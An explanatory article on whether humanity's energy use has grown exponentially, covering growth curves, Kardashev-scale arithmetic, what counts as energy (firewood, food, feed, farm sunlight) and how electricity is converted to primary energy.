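# Has humanity's energy use grown exponentially? How to measure it, test it and extrapolate it

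## The claim and the quantities needed to judge it

World energy use is the total energy that people draw from fuels, rivers, wind, sunlight and atomic nuclei to heat, move, light and make things. In 2025 it passed 600 exajoules for the first time, 1.7% more than in 2024, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026). An exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules, and one joule will lift an apple by about a metre. Energy use has risen six-fold over the past 75 years. It climbs so steeply on a chart covering two or three centuries that many writers call it exponential. Some extend the curve until humanity uses as much power as a planet receives from its star, or as the star gives off.

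### Two readings of the same curve

The common claim is that energy use has grown by a steady percentage for centuries, so its growth can be extrapolated. The physicist Tom Murphy published a widely read version in 2011 on his blog, Do the Math. He plotted energy use in the United States since 1650, including wood, and found a remarkably steady rise of 2.9% a year. He then applied a lower rate of 2.3%, which multiplies energy use by ten every century, to the whole world. At that rate, humanity would need all the sunlight reaching the Earth's surface after about 400 years and the Sun's entire output after about 1,350. Murphy did this to show that such growth cannot last, and he conceded that it should slow as population levels off. The United States also grew in those years from a few coastal colonies into a continental nation, so its steady growth in energy use is weak evidence about the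 world.

On the rival reading, total energy use has risen, but much of the rise comes from population growth. An appendix to *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) gives rough estimates of human energy use, including food, from prehistory onwards. It puts annual use at 3.6 gigajoules (billion joules) per person when there were about 100,000 people, and 76 gigajoules per person in 2021, when there were 8 billion. Energy per person therefore rose about 21-fold, while population rose 80,000-fold. Most of that 80,000-fold growth happened before anyone burned much coal. Since the population was one billion and each person used about 18 gigajoules a year, population has risen eight-fold and energy per person about four-fold. Population growth is the larger factor over this later period, but the rise in energy per person is also substantial.

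Better efficiency is also part of the rival reading. People now get more light, heat and motion from each joule, so some of the gain in what energy does for them has needed no extra energy. The most radical part of this reading concerns farming. *The Sunlight Budget of Earth* (Clamons, 2025) estimates that today's crops, managed woods and grazing land absorb sunlight at about 22 trillion watts, slightly more than the 19 trillion watts of fuel and electricity in the standard statistics. If that sunlight counts as human energy use, farming societies already used a vast amount of energy before the first steam engine, and the modern curve starts from a much higher level.

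### Energy, power and useful energy

Energy is the capacity to do work or supply heat, and its unit is the joule. Power is energy per unit of time, and its unit is the watt, one joule per second. The average person used 76 gigajoules in 2021, an average of about 2,400 watts, which is as much as two dozen human bodies give off at roughly 100 watts each. World energy use is easier to express in terawatts (TW). One terawatt is 10¹² watts, or about 31.6 exajoules a year, so the world's 600 exajoules a year is about 19 TW. A chart of energy used per year is therefore also a chart of power, and the curve has the same shape in either unit.

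It matters a good deal whether the chart plots primary or useful energy. Primary energy is energy as people take it from nature, such as coal, crude oil, wood, or sunlight turned into electricity. Useful energy is the heat, motion or light that remains for the task after conversion losses. Smil (2017), in *Energy and Civilization*, gives efficiencies of less than 5% for steam locomotives and less than 2% for incandescent light, against more than 90% for many modern natural-gas furnaces and boilers. He puts the world average in 1900 at no more than 20%. The think tank Ember estimates in the Energy Institute's review that about two-thirds of world energy supply is still lost as waste heat, and Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source* gives about the same loss for fossil fuels alone.

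If the useful share of primary energy has risen from a fifth to a third since 1900, useful energy has grown by a factor about two-thirds larger than primary energy has, which adds some 0.4 percentage points to its yearly growth rate. This figure is rough because the two shares come from different accounts. But the growth rate of "energy use" depends on whether it means primary or useful energy, even leaving aside the question of farming.

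### Four shapes of growth

Growth is exponential when a quantity rises by the same percentage every year. If P₀ is the power at the start and r the yearly rate, the power after t years is

P(t) = P₀ × e^(rt)

Setting e^(rT) = 2 gives the doubling time, T = ln 2 / r, or about 0.693 divided by the rate. At 2% a year, energy use doubles about every 35 years. The doubling time doesn't depend on the starting size, so going from 1 TW to 2 TW takes as long as going from 10 TW to 20 TW.

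Published growth rates for world energy use range from 2.0% to 2.6% a year, depending on the years and the method. Mullan and Haqq-Misra (2018), in *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications*, fitted one exponential to 1850–2015 and another to the last four decades of that period. Three other papers use data that start in the mid-1960s. *2060* (2022) forecasts humanity's future energy use, *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) predicts that demand from AI will determine the growth rate from now on, and *Kardashev's Conundrum* (Gurovich, 2026) fits an exponential to sixty annual totals.

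| Source | What grew | Years | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the Math | US energy use | 1650–2009 | 2.9% | 24 years |
| Mullan and Haqq-Misra | World power use | 1850–2015 | 2.6% | 27 years |
| *2060* | World energy use | 1965–2020 | 2.43% | 29 years |
| *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* | World energy use | 1964–2024 | 2.14% | 32 years |
| Gurovich | World energy use | 1965–2024 | 2.01% | 34 years |
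| Mullan and Haqq-Misra | World power use | 1975–2015 | 2.0% | 35 years |

Small differences in the growth rate compound, so an extrapolation from a badly chosen rate can go wrong within a lifetime. In 1975 the astrophysicist Sebastian von Hoerner extrapolated at 7% a year, a figure from Western economies in a boom. At that rate, energy use grows about thirty-fold in fifty years, whereas the measured world total has grown six-fold in seventy-five years.

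The quickest way to check whether the percentage growth rate has been constant is to use a logarithmic chart. Equal distances on its vertical axis stand for equal ratios, so the step from 1 TW to 10 TW is as tall as the step from 10 TW to 100 TW. Taking logarithms of the formula above gives log₁₀ P = log₁₀ P₀ + (r / 2.303) × t, which is a straight line whose slope depends only on the growth rate. The curve bends downwards where the percentage rate is falling and upwards where it is rising. An ordinary chart doesn't help with this, because many kinds of growth look like a sudden take-off if the chart covers a long enough period.

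It is still easy to mistake a curve for a straight line by eye, particularly when the axis spans many powers of ten and makes a real bend look slight. For example, after Murphy published his chart, a reader pointed out that US energy use had departed from the straight line in recent decades, and Murphy responded with a post on Do the Math that tried an S-shaped curve instead.

Three other shapes compete with the exponential:

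- Linear growth adds the same amount each year, so its percentage rate falls as the total gets larger. Gurovich's straight-line fit adds 0.244 TW a year, which was 4.9% of world energy use in 1965 and only 1.2% in 2024.
- Hyperbolic growth has a percentage rate that itself rises with size, so that the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. In 1960 von Foerster and colleagues found this pattern in the history of world population, and von Hoerner later calculated that the infinity would arrive in 2026. The actual population that year is a little over 8 billion.
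- Logistic growth starts out nearly exponential and levels off at a ceiling. Mullan and Haqq-Misra drew one with an arbitrary ceiling of 63 TW and a midpoint in 2050, and found that it, too, fitted the historical data adequately.

The logistic result matters most for extrapolation. Well before its midpoint, a logistic curve is almost indistinguishable from an exponential, so a good exponential fit to past data cannot by itself rule out a ceiling a few decades ahead.

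### Sagan's formula and why it flattens growth

Extrapolations of energy use usually end on the Kardashev scale. The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed it in 1964 while estimating how powerful a radio signal another civilisation could send, and his Type I was simply the humanity of his day, at 4 TW. The astronomer Carl Sagan later spaced the types evenly, ten powers of ten apart, and allowed values in between. In the form that Gurses (2026), in *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales*, uses, the formula is

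K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10

with P in watts. Type I then stands at 10¹⁶ watts, Type II at 10²⁶, which is close to the output of the Sun, and Type III at 10³⁶, the scale of a galaxy. For a world that uses about 20 TW, P is 2 × 10¹³ watts. Its logarithm is 13.3, subtracting 6 leaves 7.3, and dividing by 10 gives K = 0.73. The 19 TW of the latest statistics gives the same result to two decimals.

Other papers give slightly different values for the same world. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of ways to detect alien technology, gets 0.67 from 19.6 TW because it sets Type II at the Sun's actual output of 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts instead of Sagan's round 10²⁶. Type I is also popularly defined as using all the starlight that reaches a planet. This definition came after Kardashev, and Gurses notes that the earliest known instance dates from 1994. For the Earth it means about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts,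 seventeen times Sagan's threshold, so any date for "reaching Type I" needs its threshold stated.

At a K of 0.73, humanity uses one five-hundredth of the power of a Type I civilization and would need about nine more doublings to reach it, although 0.73 looks like nearly three-quarters of the way. K is a logarithm divided by ten, so each step of 0.1 stands for a ten-fold increase in power, as *Galactic-scale macro-engineering* (2014) explains. The four-fold rise in world energy use between 1965 and 2024 moved K from 0.67 to 0.73. If growth had run at 1% a year for fifty years instead of 2%, K would be only 0.02 lower, so a chart of K barely shows a halving of the growth rate. *2060* extends K into the future as a straight line, which assumes exponential growth in power, the point in dispute, although it acknowledges that the historical values of K do not follow a straight line.

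### What depends on the answer

The date when humanity reaches Type I, taken here as 10¹⁶ watts, depends directly on how energy use grows. Starting from 20 TW, it takes about 310 years at 2% annual growth and about 620 at 1%. If energy use instead rises by a constant 0.244 TW a year, it takes some 41,000 years, and a straight line with that slope fits the data since 1965 as well as the exponential does. Published forecasts therefore differ widely. Mullan and Haqq-Misra give about 2260, while *The Search for Technosignatures* extends the trend since 1975 and gives about 2500. *Energy, incessant obsolescence, and the first interstellar missions* (2011) used the spread of yearly growth rates between 1980 and 2007 and a threshold of 2.1 × 10¹⁶ watts. Its central date was 2390, with an early date of 2209 and a late date of 6498.

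The question also matters to astronomers who search for civilisations that surround a star with energy collectors, because the waste heat of such a structure would glow in the infrared. According to *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024), estimates of how long a species takes to climb the scale often assume constant exponential growth. If energy use instead grows linearly or levels off, few civilisations would ever build such a structure, and Gurovich offers this as a reason why surveys have confirmed none. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) estimates that humanity uses about one part in ten million of the starlight it intercepts, a figure that counts solar panels but not the sunlight used in agriculture.

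The answer also matters for forecasts of long-run economic growth. Do the Math's *Can Economic Growth Last?* (2011) points out that in the first half of the twentieth century the world economy grew about as fast as the 2.9%-a-year trend in energy use. Since then the economy has grown faster than energy use. Over the 75 years of the Energy Institute's record, the economy grew 14-fold and energy use six-fold, or about 3.5% and 2.4% a year. If energy use has to stop growing, the economy can keep growing only as long as people keep getting more value from each joule.

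Judging the claim takes five steps, in order. The first is to define human energy use, because including the sunlight that falls on farms changes the height of the whole early curve. The second is to check where the numbers come from, since nobody metered firewood in 1800. The third is to test which curve fits the data, and the fourth is to work out how much of the growth came from more people, more energy per person and changes in efficiency. Extrapolation comes last, because a growth rate that depends heavily on a rising population will not last once the population stops rising.

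## Choosing what to count and checking where the numbers come from

The Energy Institute's total for world energy use in 2025, 600 exajoules (EJ), counts commercially traded fuels and the electricity from nuclear plants, dams, wind turbines and solar panels. It leaves out the wood that families gather and the dung that they dry for fuel, as well as everything that people and their animals eat. An energy boundary is a rule about which flows count as human energy use. Moving the boundary changes today's total by a modest fraction but the total for 1800 by a factor of 60 or more, so it has a large effect on the growth rate between those dates.

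### From traded fuels to animal feed

The narrowest boundary in common use covers traded fuels and electricity. For 2025 the Energy Institute gives 201 EJ of oil, 166 EJ of coal, 151 EJ of natural gas, 31 EJ of nuclear power, 16 EJ of hydropower and 35 EJ of other renewables. The total equals 73 gigajoules (GJ) per person, and fossil fuels supplied 86% of it. These are the most reliable energy figures available, because nearly all of this energy passes through a meter, a customs office or a company's accounts. The total includes some fuel that is never burned, such as oil made into road bitumen or plastic, which the Energy Institute subtracts only when it calculates carbon emissions.

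Statistics on traded fuels leave out firewood, charcoal and food, so they greatly understate energy use in places where people still cook on wood. The Energy Institute's figure for Eastern Africa in 2025, for example, is 4.5 GJ per person. Lenton, Pichler and Weisz estimate in *Revolutions in energy input and material cycling* that a human body needs about 3.5 GJ of food a year and that a forager with a cooking fire used some 7 to 15 GJ. Comparing these figures would wrongly suggest that the average person in Eastern Africa today uses less energy than someone in the Stone Age.

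A wider boundary therefore adds traditional biomass, meaning the wood, charcoal, crop waste and dung that people burn for heat. Even in a history of modern energy, leaving it out can make a change of fuel look like growth. A household that switched from firewood to coal in the nineteenth century may have been no warmer than before, but all of its coal counts as new energy under the traded-fuel boundary.

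Nobody meters firewood, so estimates of its use are rougher, although they agree quite well for recent decades. Encyclopédie de l'énergie's *World Energy Consumption 1800-2000*, a reconstruction of two centuries of fuel use, gives 938 million tonnes of oil equivalent for traditional biomass in 1990. The World Energy Council, an international industry body, gives 930 million. Both come to about 39 EJ. If people burn about as much today, including it raises the world total for 2025 from 600 EJ to about 640 EJ.

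The firewood estimate is the least certain part of the modern total. Many charts use a long series of firewood estimates from Vaclav Smil. Our World in Data's *Traditional biomass (TWh, direct energy)* (2025) notes that this series stops in 2015, so later values depend on an assumption about what happened next. But an error of a quarter in the firewood figure would change the 2025 total by less than 2%. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that compiles energy statistics, includes firewood in its "total energy supply". IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) uses this broader measure for its 2023, 2024 and 2025 world totals, so they are not interchangeable with the Energy Institute's.

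Lenton and colleagues go further and include the energy in the plants that people eat and feed to their animals. This kind of account describes a society's social metabolism. Its advocates make the strong argument that an ox pulling a plough does the job of a tractor, so if the tractor's diesel counts as energy use, the ox's hay should too. International statistics leave out food and feed, so Lenton and colleagues consider them unsuitable for a history that starts before industrialization.

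Food alone, at 3.5 GJ for each of 8.2 billion people, comes to 29 EJ a year, less than 5% of traded energy. Animal feed adds far more. Lenton and colleagues put world energy use in 2000 at 600 EJ with food and feed included, while the World Energy Council and the Encyclopédie de l'énergie, which leave both out, give 387 EJ and 449 EJ.

The world used 600 EJ in 2000 on one boundary and 600 EJ in 2025 on another. The figures match by coincidence, and a chart that joined them would show no growth for 25 years. Figures per person can mislead in the same way. Lenton and colleagues estimate 45 to 75 GJ a year for people in farming societies, and the Energy Institute's world average of 73 GJ for 2025 falls inside that range. On the same basis as the farming estimate, the average in 2000 was already about 100 GJ.

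What to count depends on how far back the curve goes. Leaving out firewood makes little difference to a curve that starts in 1965, but a curve that starts in 1800 has to include it, because firewood and other plant fuels were then nearly the whole supply. A curve that starts with the first farmers also has to include animal feed, because animals pulled the ploughs. The count could even include the sunlight that falls on fields. The same things have to be counted at both ends of the curve.

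### Converting electricity to primary energy

Burning a tonne of coal releases a known amount of heat, so statisticians can put fuels on a common scale without much argument. Dams and solar panels generate electricity without burning fuel, so statisticians have to decide how much primary energy that electricity represents before they can add it to coal and oil. They have used two main methods.

Statisticians using the substitution method count the fuel a power station would have burned to make the same electricity, while those using direct accounting count the energy in the electricity itself. The Energy Institute now uses a version of direct accounting called the physical energy content method. For solar, wind and water power, it counts the electricity produced, but for nuclear and geothermal plants it counts the heat that drives the turbines.

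Ritchie and Rosado (2026), in *How primary energy is measured has changed across our charts*, compare the primary energy counted for 100 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 0.36 EJ, of electricity from different sources. A coal plant loses about two-thirds of its fuel's energy as heat, so it burns about 300 TWh of coal to produce that much electricity. For solar power, the substitution method divides 100 TWh by a typical power-station efficiency of 40% to get 250 TWh, whereas the physical energy content method counts only the 100 TWh of electricity. A nuclear plant turns about 33% of its heat into electricity, so the physical energy content method divides 100 TWh by 0.33 to get about 300 TWh.

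| Source of 100 TWh of electricity | Substitution method | Physical energy content method |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 300 TWh | 300 TWh |
| Nuclear | 250 TWh | about 300 TWh |
| Solar panels, wind or hydropower | 250 TWh | 100 TWh |

The Energy Institute no longer publishes figures on the substitution method. Our World in Data, the website behind many popular energy charts, also switched away from it in August 2026. Its explainer *What’s the difference between direct and substituted primary energy?* (2021) now carries a notice that it is out of date. Ritchie and Rosado point out that the new method applies to the whole historical series, so the change leaves no jump in the curve. A discrepancy appears only when someone compares a new chart with an old one, or a growth rate from new data with one fitted to old data.

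The choice of accounting method changes the totals noticeably. Solar panels and nuclear plants each produced just under 9% of the world's electricity in 2025, but the Energy Institute's total includes 31 EJ for nuclear power and only about 10 EJ for solar. Converting the 2025 figures back to the substitution method at 40% efficiency would add about 24 EJ for hydropower and 30 EJ for wind and solar, and subtract about 5 EJ for nuclear power. This would raise world energy use to about 650 EJ, 8% more than the published figure, and lower the fossil share from 86% to 80%.

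The assumed efficiency has varied too. Physics World quotes the oil company BP, which used to publish the Statistical Review, as assuming 38%, the efficiency of a modern thermal power station. An efficiency of 38% multiplies hydropower or wind output by 2.6, while 41%, the upper end of Ritchie and Rosado's range, multiplies it by 2.4. The IEA once used its own partial substitution method, reasoning that hydro, wind and solar power had displaced electricity from fuel-burning plants.

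Conversion rules can also change the growth rate, because the share of electricity that needs converting rises over time. The Encyclopédie de l'énergie's total for 1960 is 3,323 million tonnes of oil equivalent, and the World Energy Council's is 3,306 million. By 2000 the totals were 10,714 million and 9,242 million, a gap of 16%. The Encyclopédie attributes most of the gap to different conversions for electricity; the amount that dams and reactors produced is not in dispute. Over the forty years, one series grows at 3.0% a year and the other at 2.6%. Over a century, that difference alone would put the totals about 40% apart.

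Substitution counts a unit of electricity from a wind farm the same as one from a coal plant, so a country that replaces coal with wind does not appear to use much less energy. But the total then includes fuel that nobody burned. The physical energy content method stays closer to actual energy flows, which suits comparisons with the output of a planet or a star. With this method, though, if solar panels replace 100 TWh of coal-fired electricity, the total falls by 200 TWh even though people use just as much electricity. Solar generation rose by 30% in 2025. If solar keeps replacing coal, primary energy measured by physical content will grow more slowly than the light, heat and motion that people get from it.

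The physical method isn't fully consistent either, since it counts the energy going into a coal plant but only the energy coming out of a solar panel. Counting the sunlight that strikes the panel would make solar power's figure several times larger, and we would then have to decide whether to count the sunlight that strikes a field of wheat too.

### Annual statistics since 1965

The modern record began in 1952 as a six-page report on the oil industry for a handful of BP executives. It grew into the *Statistical Review*, which is now in its 75th edition and has historical tables starting in 1965. The Energy Institute compiles it from government sources and published data. Our World in Data's *Energy mix* (2026) uses these figures for the world from 1965 to 2025 and fills gaps for particular countries and years with data from the US Energy Information Administration.

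This is the only part of the long series that supports a growth rate for a single year. The Energy Institute's totals are 592.18 EJ for 2024 and 600.31 EJ for 2025, a rise of 1.4%, but the published growth rate is 1.7%. The Energy Institute adjusts for the leap year in 2024 by comparing daily averages, which were 1.618 EJ in 2024 and 1.645 EJ in 2025. The same adjustment explains why Carbon Brief reports a rise of 10 EJ when the two totals differ by only 8 EJ. The correction makes no practical difference over ten years or more, and the Energy Institute leaves it out of its ten-year growth rates.

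The Energy Institute also revises past years when it gets better data, so fitting the same kind of curve to the same period can give slightly different growth rates if the editions differ. Revisions and leap years matter much less than how electricity is converted, which changes the 2025 total by 8%. For traded energy since 1965, the main risk is therefore mixing two accounting methods. The data are otherwise good enough to test one growth curve against another.

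### Reconstructions from 1800 to 1965

For the years before 1965, the energy-mix series relies on estimates from an appendix to the second edition of Smil's *Energy Transitions* (2017). These are reconstructions by one scholar, who had only patchy records of coal, oil and waterpower and no worldwide records of firewood.

Three reconstructions of humanity's energy use in 1950 agree to within about 3.5%. The Encyclopédie de l'énergie gives 2,158 million tonnes of oil equivalent for all sources, or 90 EJ. The American engineer Palmer Putnam gave 2,222 million, in a series that ended that year, and the economist Wladimir Woytinsky gave 2,148 million. These estimates may not be independent, because authors who reconstruct the same years tend to draw on the same production statistics, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are accurate.

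For the nineteenth century, the Encyclopédie could find only Putnam's series to compare with its own, and the two differ significantly in 1860. The Encyclopédie attributes the difference to the limitations of Putnam's assessments. That may well be correct, but a disagreement between only two series can't show which is wrong.

The main difficulty is estimating how much firewood people burned. Smil estimates that the world used roughly 6,000 TWh (about 22 EJ) of energy in 1800, of which coal supplied only about 100 TWh and plant fuels more than 98%. The world then had about a billion people, so this is about 22 GJ per person. Historians have evidence of how much wood households burned in particular places, above all in Europe and North America, but a world total also requires a figure for peasants in India and China. The total is therefore closer to an informed guess about the average person's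 use than to a count.

The Energy Institute's annual total for 1965 onwards leaves out firewood, but a reconstruction of the nineteenth century makes sense only if it includes it. Joining the two series therefore requires adding firewood to the later years or removing it from the earlier ones. Otherwise energy use appears to drop in 1965, and the growth rate since 1800 comes out too low. The error is fairly small today, when firewood is about 6% of the total, but it would have been much larger in the 1960s. Both series also need the same conversion method for electricity.

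Reconstructions are therefore good enough to estimate average growth over several decades of the twentieth century. For the nineteenth century, they show the rise of coal well but total energy use poorly. A bend in the curve around 1850 could reflect a change in how people lived or in how Smil estimated energy use.

### Before 1800, the curve follows population

There are no energy statistics for ancient or prehistoric times, so researchers estimate the world total by multiplying an estimate of the population by an assumed energy use per person. For the start of farming, more than 11,000 years ago, Lenton and colleagues openly assume 2 to 4 million people who each used 7 to 15 GJ a year. Multiplying the two low figures gives 14 petajoules (PJ, a thousandth of an exajoule) and multiplying the two high figures gives 60 PJ, which is exactly the range they report.

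For 1500 they give a population of about 450 million and total energy use of about 20 EJ, a thirtieth of the 600 EJ in 2000. That is about 44 GJ per person, at the bottom of their range of 45 to 75 GJ for farming societies. At 75 GJ per person, the total for 1500 would be 34 EJ, and energy use in 2000 would be 18 times as high instead of 30.

| Date | People | Energy per person per year | World total per year |
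|---|---|---|---|
| Start of farming | 2–4 million | 7–15 GJ | 14–60 PJ |
| 1500 | about 450 million | about 44 GJ | about 20 EJ |
| 1850 | 1.3 billion | 43 GJ | 56 EJ |
| 2000 | 6 billion | 100 GJ | 600 EJ |

The figures per person for 1500, 1850 and 2000 in this table are Lenton and colleagues' energy totals divided by their population figures. Between 1500 and 1850, energy per person stays at 43 or 44 GJ, so total energy and population both grow by about 0.3% a year. A chart of the energy totals for those 350 years is therefore a chart of population in different units, and any pattern in the population estimates also appears in the energy curve. For example, the hyperbolic growth that von Foerster and colleagues found in world population would reappear in such an energy series regardless of how much energy people actually used.

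It is circular to use the curve to show that energy drove population growth, or that energy use has always risen with population. Wherever the assumed energy use per person is constant or rising, the calculated total must rise with population.

Treating two such totals as separate pieces of evidence is also risky. Lenton and colleagues take their figure for 1500 from a model in *Sociometabolic transitions defining the Anthropocene* (Fischer-Kowalski, Krausmann and Pallua, 2014), which describes it as a "toy" model. The model divides humanity into foragers, farmers and industrial societies, and gives each group a rate of energy use per person. In its results, human pressure on the environment, measured as population times energy use per person, rose about five-fold between the years 1 and 1500, with population and energy use per person contributing about equally.

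The estimate for the year 1 depends on the assumed rate per person. If population and energy use per person each a little more than doubled between the year 1 and 1500, a total of 20 EJ in 1500 implies about 4 EJ in the year 1. If farmers in the year 1 instead used as much energy as farmers in 1500, the total for the year 1 would be about 9 EJ. No record exists that would let us choose between the two figures.

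Fischer-Kowalski and colleagues checked part of their model by estimating the farming population a second time from the size of cities, since townspeople had to live on what farmers could spare. They found the two estimates reasonably consistent, which supports their figures for the number of people but does not test their figures for energy use per person.

Nobody survives for long on much less than 3.5 GJ of food a year, and a cooking fire adds at least a few gigajoules, so the estimate of energy use per person for foragers is unlikely to be several times too high. Modern data give some support to the figures for farmers. Low-income countries in 2000, where most people still lived largely by farming, used an average of 42 GJ per person on the same boundary. But those countries also burned some coal and oil, and they may differ from ancient Egypt or medieval China in how many cattle people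 kept, which can greatly change feed use.

The choice of what to count can change an estimate substantially. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* gives 18 GJ per person for a world of one billion people, less than half of what Lenton and colleagues assume for farmers. Animal feed probably accounts for most of the difference.

These uncertainties hardly affect the broadest claim, that human energy use has risen by a factor of thousands since the start of farming. Lenton and colleagues put the increase at about 10,000-fold, which corresponds to the upper starting estimate of 60 PJ. Starting from 14 PJ, it would be about 43,000-fold. The gap between the two is noticeable but modest on a logarithmic chart that covers four or five powers of ten.

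Growth rates are less reliable. The average from the start of farming to 1500 is between 0.05% and 0.07% a year, a doubling time of 1,000 to 1,300 years, depending on which end of the range is correct. This average can also hide large changes within the period, including collapses in which energy use fell for centuries. The totals for this period are useful as orders of magnitude, but they can't be used to test which curve fits best, because the figures chosen for energy use per person partly determine the result.

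### What firewood does to growth since 1800

The period since 1800 is the one that most charts cover, and here the energy boundary alone can more than double the growth rate. The calculation needs only a first value, a last value and the number of years. If energy use rises from E₁ to E₂ in n years, the average growth rate r satisfies

(1 + r)ⁿ = E₂ / E₁

Including firewood, the world used about 6,000 TWh of energy in 1800. The Energy Institute's 600 EJ for 2025 is about 167,000 TWh, and adding 39 EJ of firewood makes it about 178,000 TWh. Energy use has grown nearly 30-fold in 225 years, an average of about 1.5% a year, since the 225th root of 30 is about 1.015. Leaving firewood out of the 2025 figure would be inconsistent, but it would barely change the growth rate because firewood is now a small part of the total.

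Counting only fossil fuels shortens the doubling time from 46 years to 21. Coal supplied about 100 TWh in 1800, and coal, oil and gas together supplied 518 EJ, or about 144,000 TWh, in 2025. That is growth of about 1,440-fold, or 3.3% a year.

A rough total can also include food and feed. If the average person in 1800 used 43 GJ, as in 1850, a billion people used 43 EJ. This estimate is circular in the same way as every other early total, but it gives an idea of the direction.

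| What counts as energy use | Around 1800 | Latest figure | Average growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels alone | 0.36 EJ | 518 EJ (2025) | 3.3% | 21 years |
| All traded energy plus firewood | 22 EJ | about 640 EJ (2025) | 1.5% | 46 years |
| The same plus food and feed | about 43 EJ | 600 EJ (2000) | 1.3% | 53 years |

The growth rate for fossil fuels is high mostly because people burned so little coal at the start. Any new source of energy grows fast while it is small, as solar power does now. Solar grew by 30% in a year when total energy supply grew by 1.7%. Fossil fuels were new to most of the world in 1800, and much of their later growth came from replacing wood and animal power. A growth rate for fossil fuels alone fairly describes the coal, oil and gas industries, but not human energy use as a whole.

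The 1.5% average is also lower than the rates of 2.0% to 2.4% that researchers have fitted to periods of forty years or more starting in the 1960s or 1970s. Total energy use, including firewood, must therefore have grown more slowly than 1.5% for much of the period before 1965. Coal use grew quickly in the nineteenth century, but coal was a small part of the total, which was mainly firewood, and firewood use grew slowly. Leaving firewood out removes this slow early growth and makes the curve look more like steady exponential growth than it should.

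Poor data for 1800 can't explain the difference between the growth rates with and without firewood. If the true total with firewood was half or twice Smil's estimate, average growth over 225 years would be 1.8% or 1.2%, a change of about 0.3 percentage points. Leaving out firewood makes the starting value 60 times smaller and raises the growth rate by 1.8 points. If growth continued from today's 19 TW, humanity would reach Sagan's threshold for Type I in about 190 years at the fossil-fuel rate and about 420 years at the rate that includes firewood.

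## Counting the sunlight that farming uses

The energy in food, hay and firewood came from the Sun, so a history of energy use can count all the sunlight that falls on farmland. Counted this way, humanity already uses about 450 times as much power as the standard statistics show, close to Sagan's threshold for Type I. Its energy use has grown by only about half a percent a year since 1700.

### Farming as a managed solar energy system

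Foragers live on the small part of wild vegetation that people can eat. Farmers clear trees or grass from the land, sow a few useful species and keep weeds and pests away, so the sunlight falling there feeds plants they have chosen. Krausmann (2013), in *The Social Metabolism of European Industrialization*, calls this a controlled solar energy system. Plants supplied more than 95% of primary energy in farming societies, and wind and water supplied at most a few percent.

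The energy supply of such a society depends on how much land people manage and how much each hectare yields. Krausmann puts the long-run limit for farming in a temperate climate, without fuel or fertiliser from outside, at 20 to 40 gigajoules (GJ) per hectare a year. This is an average over fields, pasture and some poor land. Someone who used 43 GJ a year, the average implied by the estimates for 1500 to 1850, therefore needed about one to two hectares. At those yields, the 4.8 billion hectares that people farm today would supply only about 100 to 190 exajoules (EJ) a year, less than a third of the fuel and electricity the world now uses.

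Farmers could get more from each hectare by farming it more intensively, but population growth tended to use up the gain, so energy per person stalled or fell. Coal removed this limit for industry, because industry's energy supply no longer depended on land area, but farming remained limited for much longer. European farms adopted tractors and cheap synthetic fertiliser on a large scale only after the Second World War, and their yields then tripled in two decades.

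These gains took a great deal of energy. In the nineteenth century, Austrian farming produced 5 to 10 joules of output for every joule people put into it. By the 1970s it produced less than one, so farming, once society's main source of energy, had become a net user of it.

### From sunlight to crop to food

Even a perfect leaf stores only a few percent of the sunlight that reaches it. In *Improving Photosynthetic Efficiency for Greater Yield*, Zhu, Long and Ort (2010) calculated the smallest possible energy loss at each stage for the two main kinds of crop, C3 and C4. C3 crops include wheat, rice and soybeans. C4 crops, such as maize and sugarcane, concentrate carbon dioxide inside their leaves before making sugar from it.

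| Stage | Sunlight left, C3 crops | Sunlight left, C4 crops |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight reaching the leaf | 100% | 100% |
| Wavelengths that plants can use | 48.7% | 48.7% |
| After reflection and transmission | 43.8% | 43.8% |
| After the extra energy of blue light turns to heat | 37.2% | 37.2% |
| After the thermodynamic limit on using the rest | 26.0% | 26.0% |
| After making sugar | 12.6% | 8.5% |
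| After photorespiration | 6.5% | 8.5% |
| After respiration: energy stored in the plant | 4.6% | 6.0% |

Photorespiration is the waste that occurs when the enzyme that normally captures carbon dioxide captures oxygen instead. C4 plants avoid this waste but use more energy to make sugar.

Real fields do much worse than this. Zhu and colleagues analyse a soybean crop grown in Illinois in 2002. Over the season each square metre received about 1,270 megajoules of sunlight, of which 620 were in wavelengths that plants can use. The leaves intercepted 89% of the usable light and turned 3.2% of that into plant matter, or 17.7 megajoules. About 60% of the energy in the plant matter, 10.6 megajoules, ended up in the beans. The plants stored 1.4% of the season's sunlight, including 0.8% in the beans. This was a good modern crop, slightly above the usual range for plant matter in temperate farming,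 which *Designing the Crops for the Future; The CropBooster Program* gives as 0.5% to 1.3%.

These percentages cover only the growing season, but the Sun also shines on stubble and bare soil, so an account of the sunlight on farmland has to cover the whole year. At 180 watts per square metre, roughly the world average at ground level, a hectare receives about 57,000 GJ a year. The beans' 106 GJ per hectare is 0.19% of that.

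The same calculation works for older and poorer fields. Lecture notes from the University of Chicago's *Earth's energy flows III* (2014) give a British grain yield of about 700 kg per hectare around 1200, and about 10,000 kg for fertilised American maize. Pellegrini and Fernández (2018), in *Crop intensification, land use, and on-farm energy-use efficiency*, take the energy content of grain as 15 GJ per tonne. They find that in 2014 the world's main crop-producing countries harvested about four times the 13 EJ of energy that went into growing the crops, or about 52 EJ from 1.36 billion hectares.

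| Field | Energy in the harvest, per hectare per year | Share of the year's sunlight |
|---|---|---|
| British grain, about 1200 | 10.5 GJ | 0.02% |
| World cropland, 2014 | about 38 GJ | 0.07% |
| Illinois soybeans, 2002 | 106 GJ | 0.19% |
| Fertilised American maize | 150 GJ | 0.26% |

The Chicago notes themselves put American maize at about 0.5%, but the yield they quote supports only about half of that.

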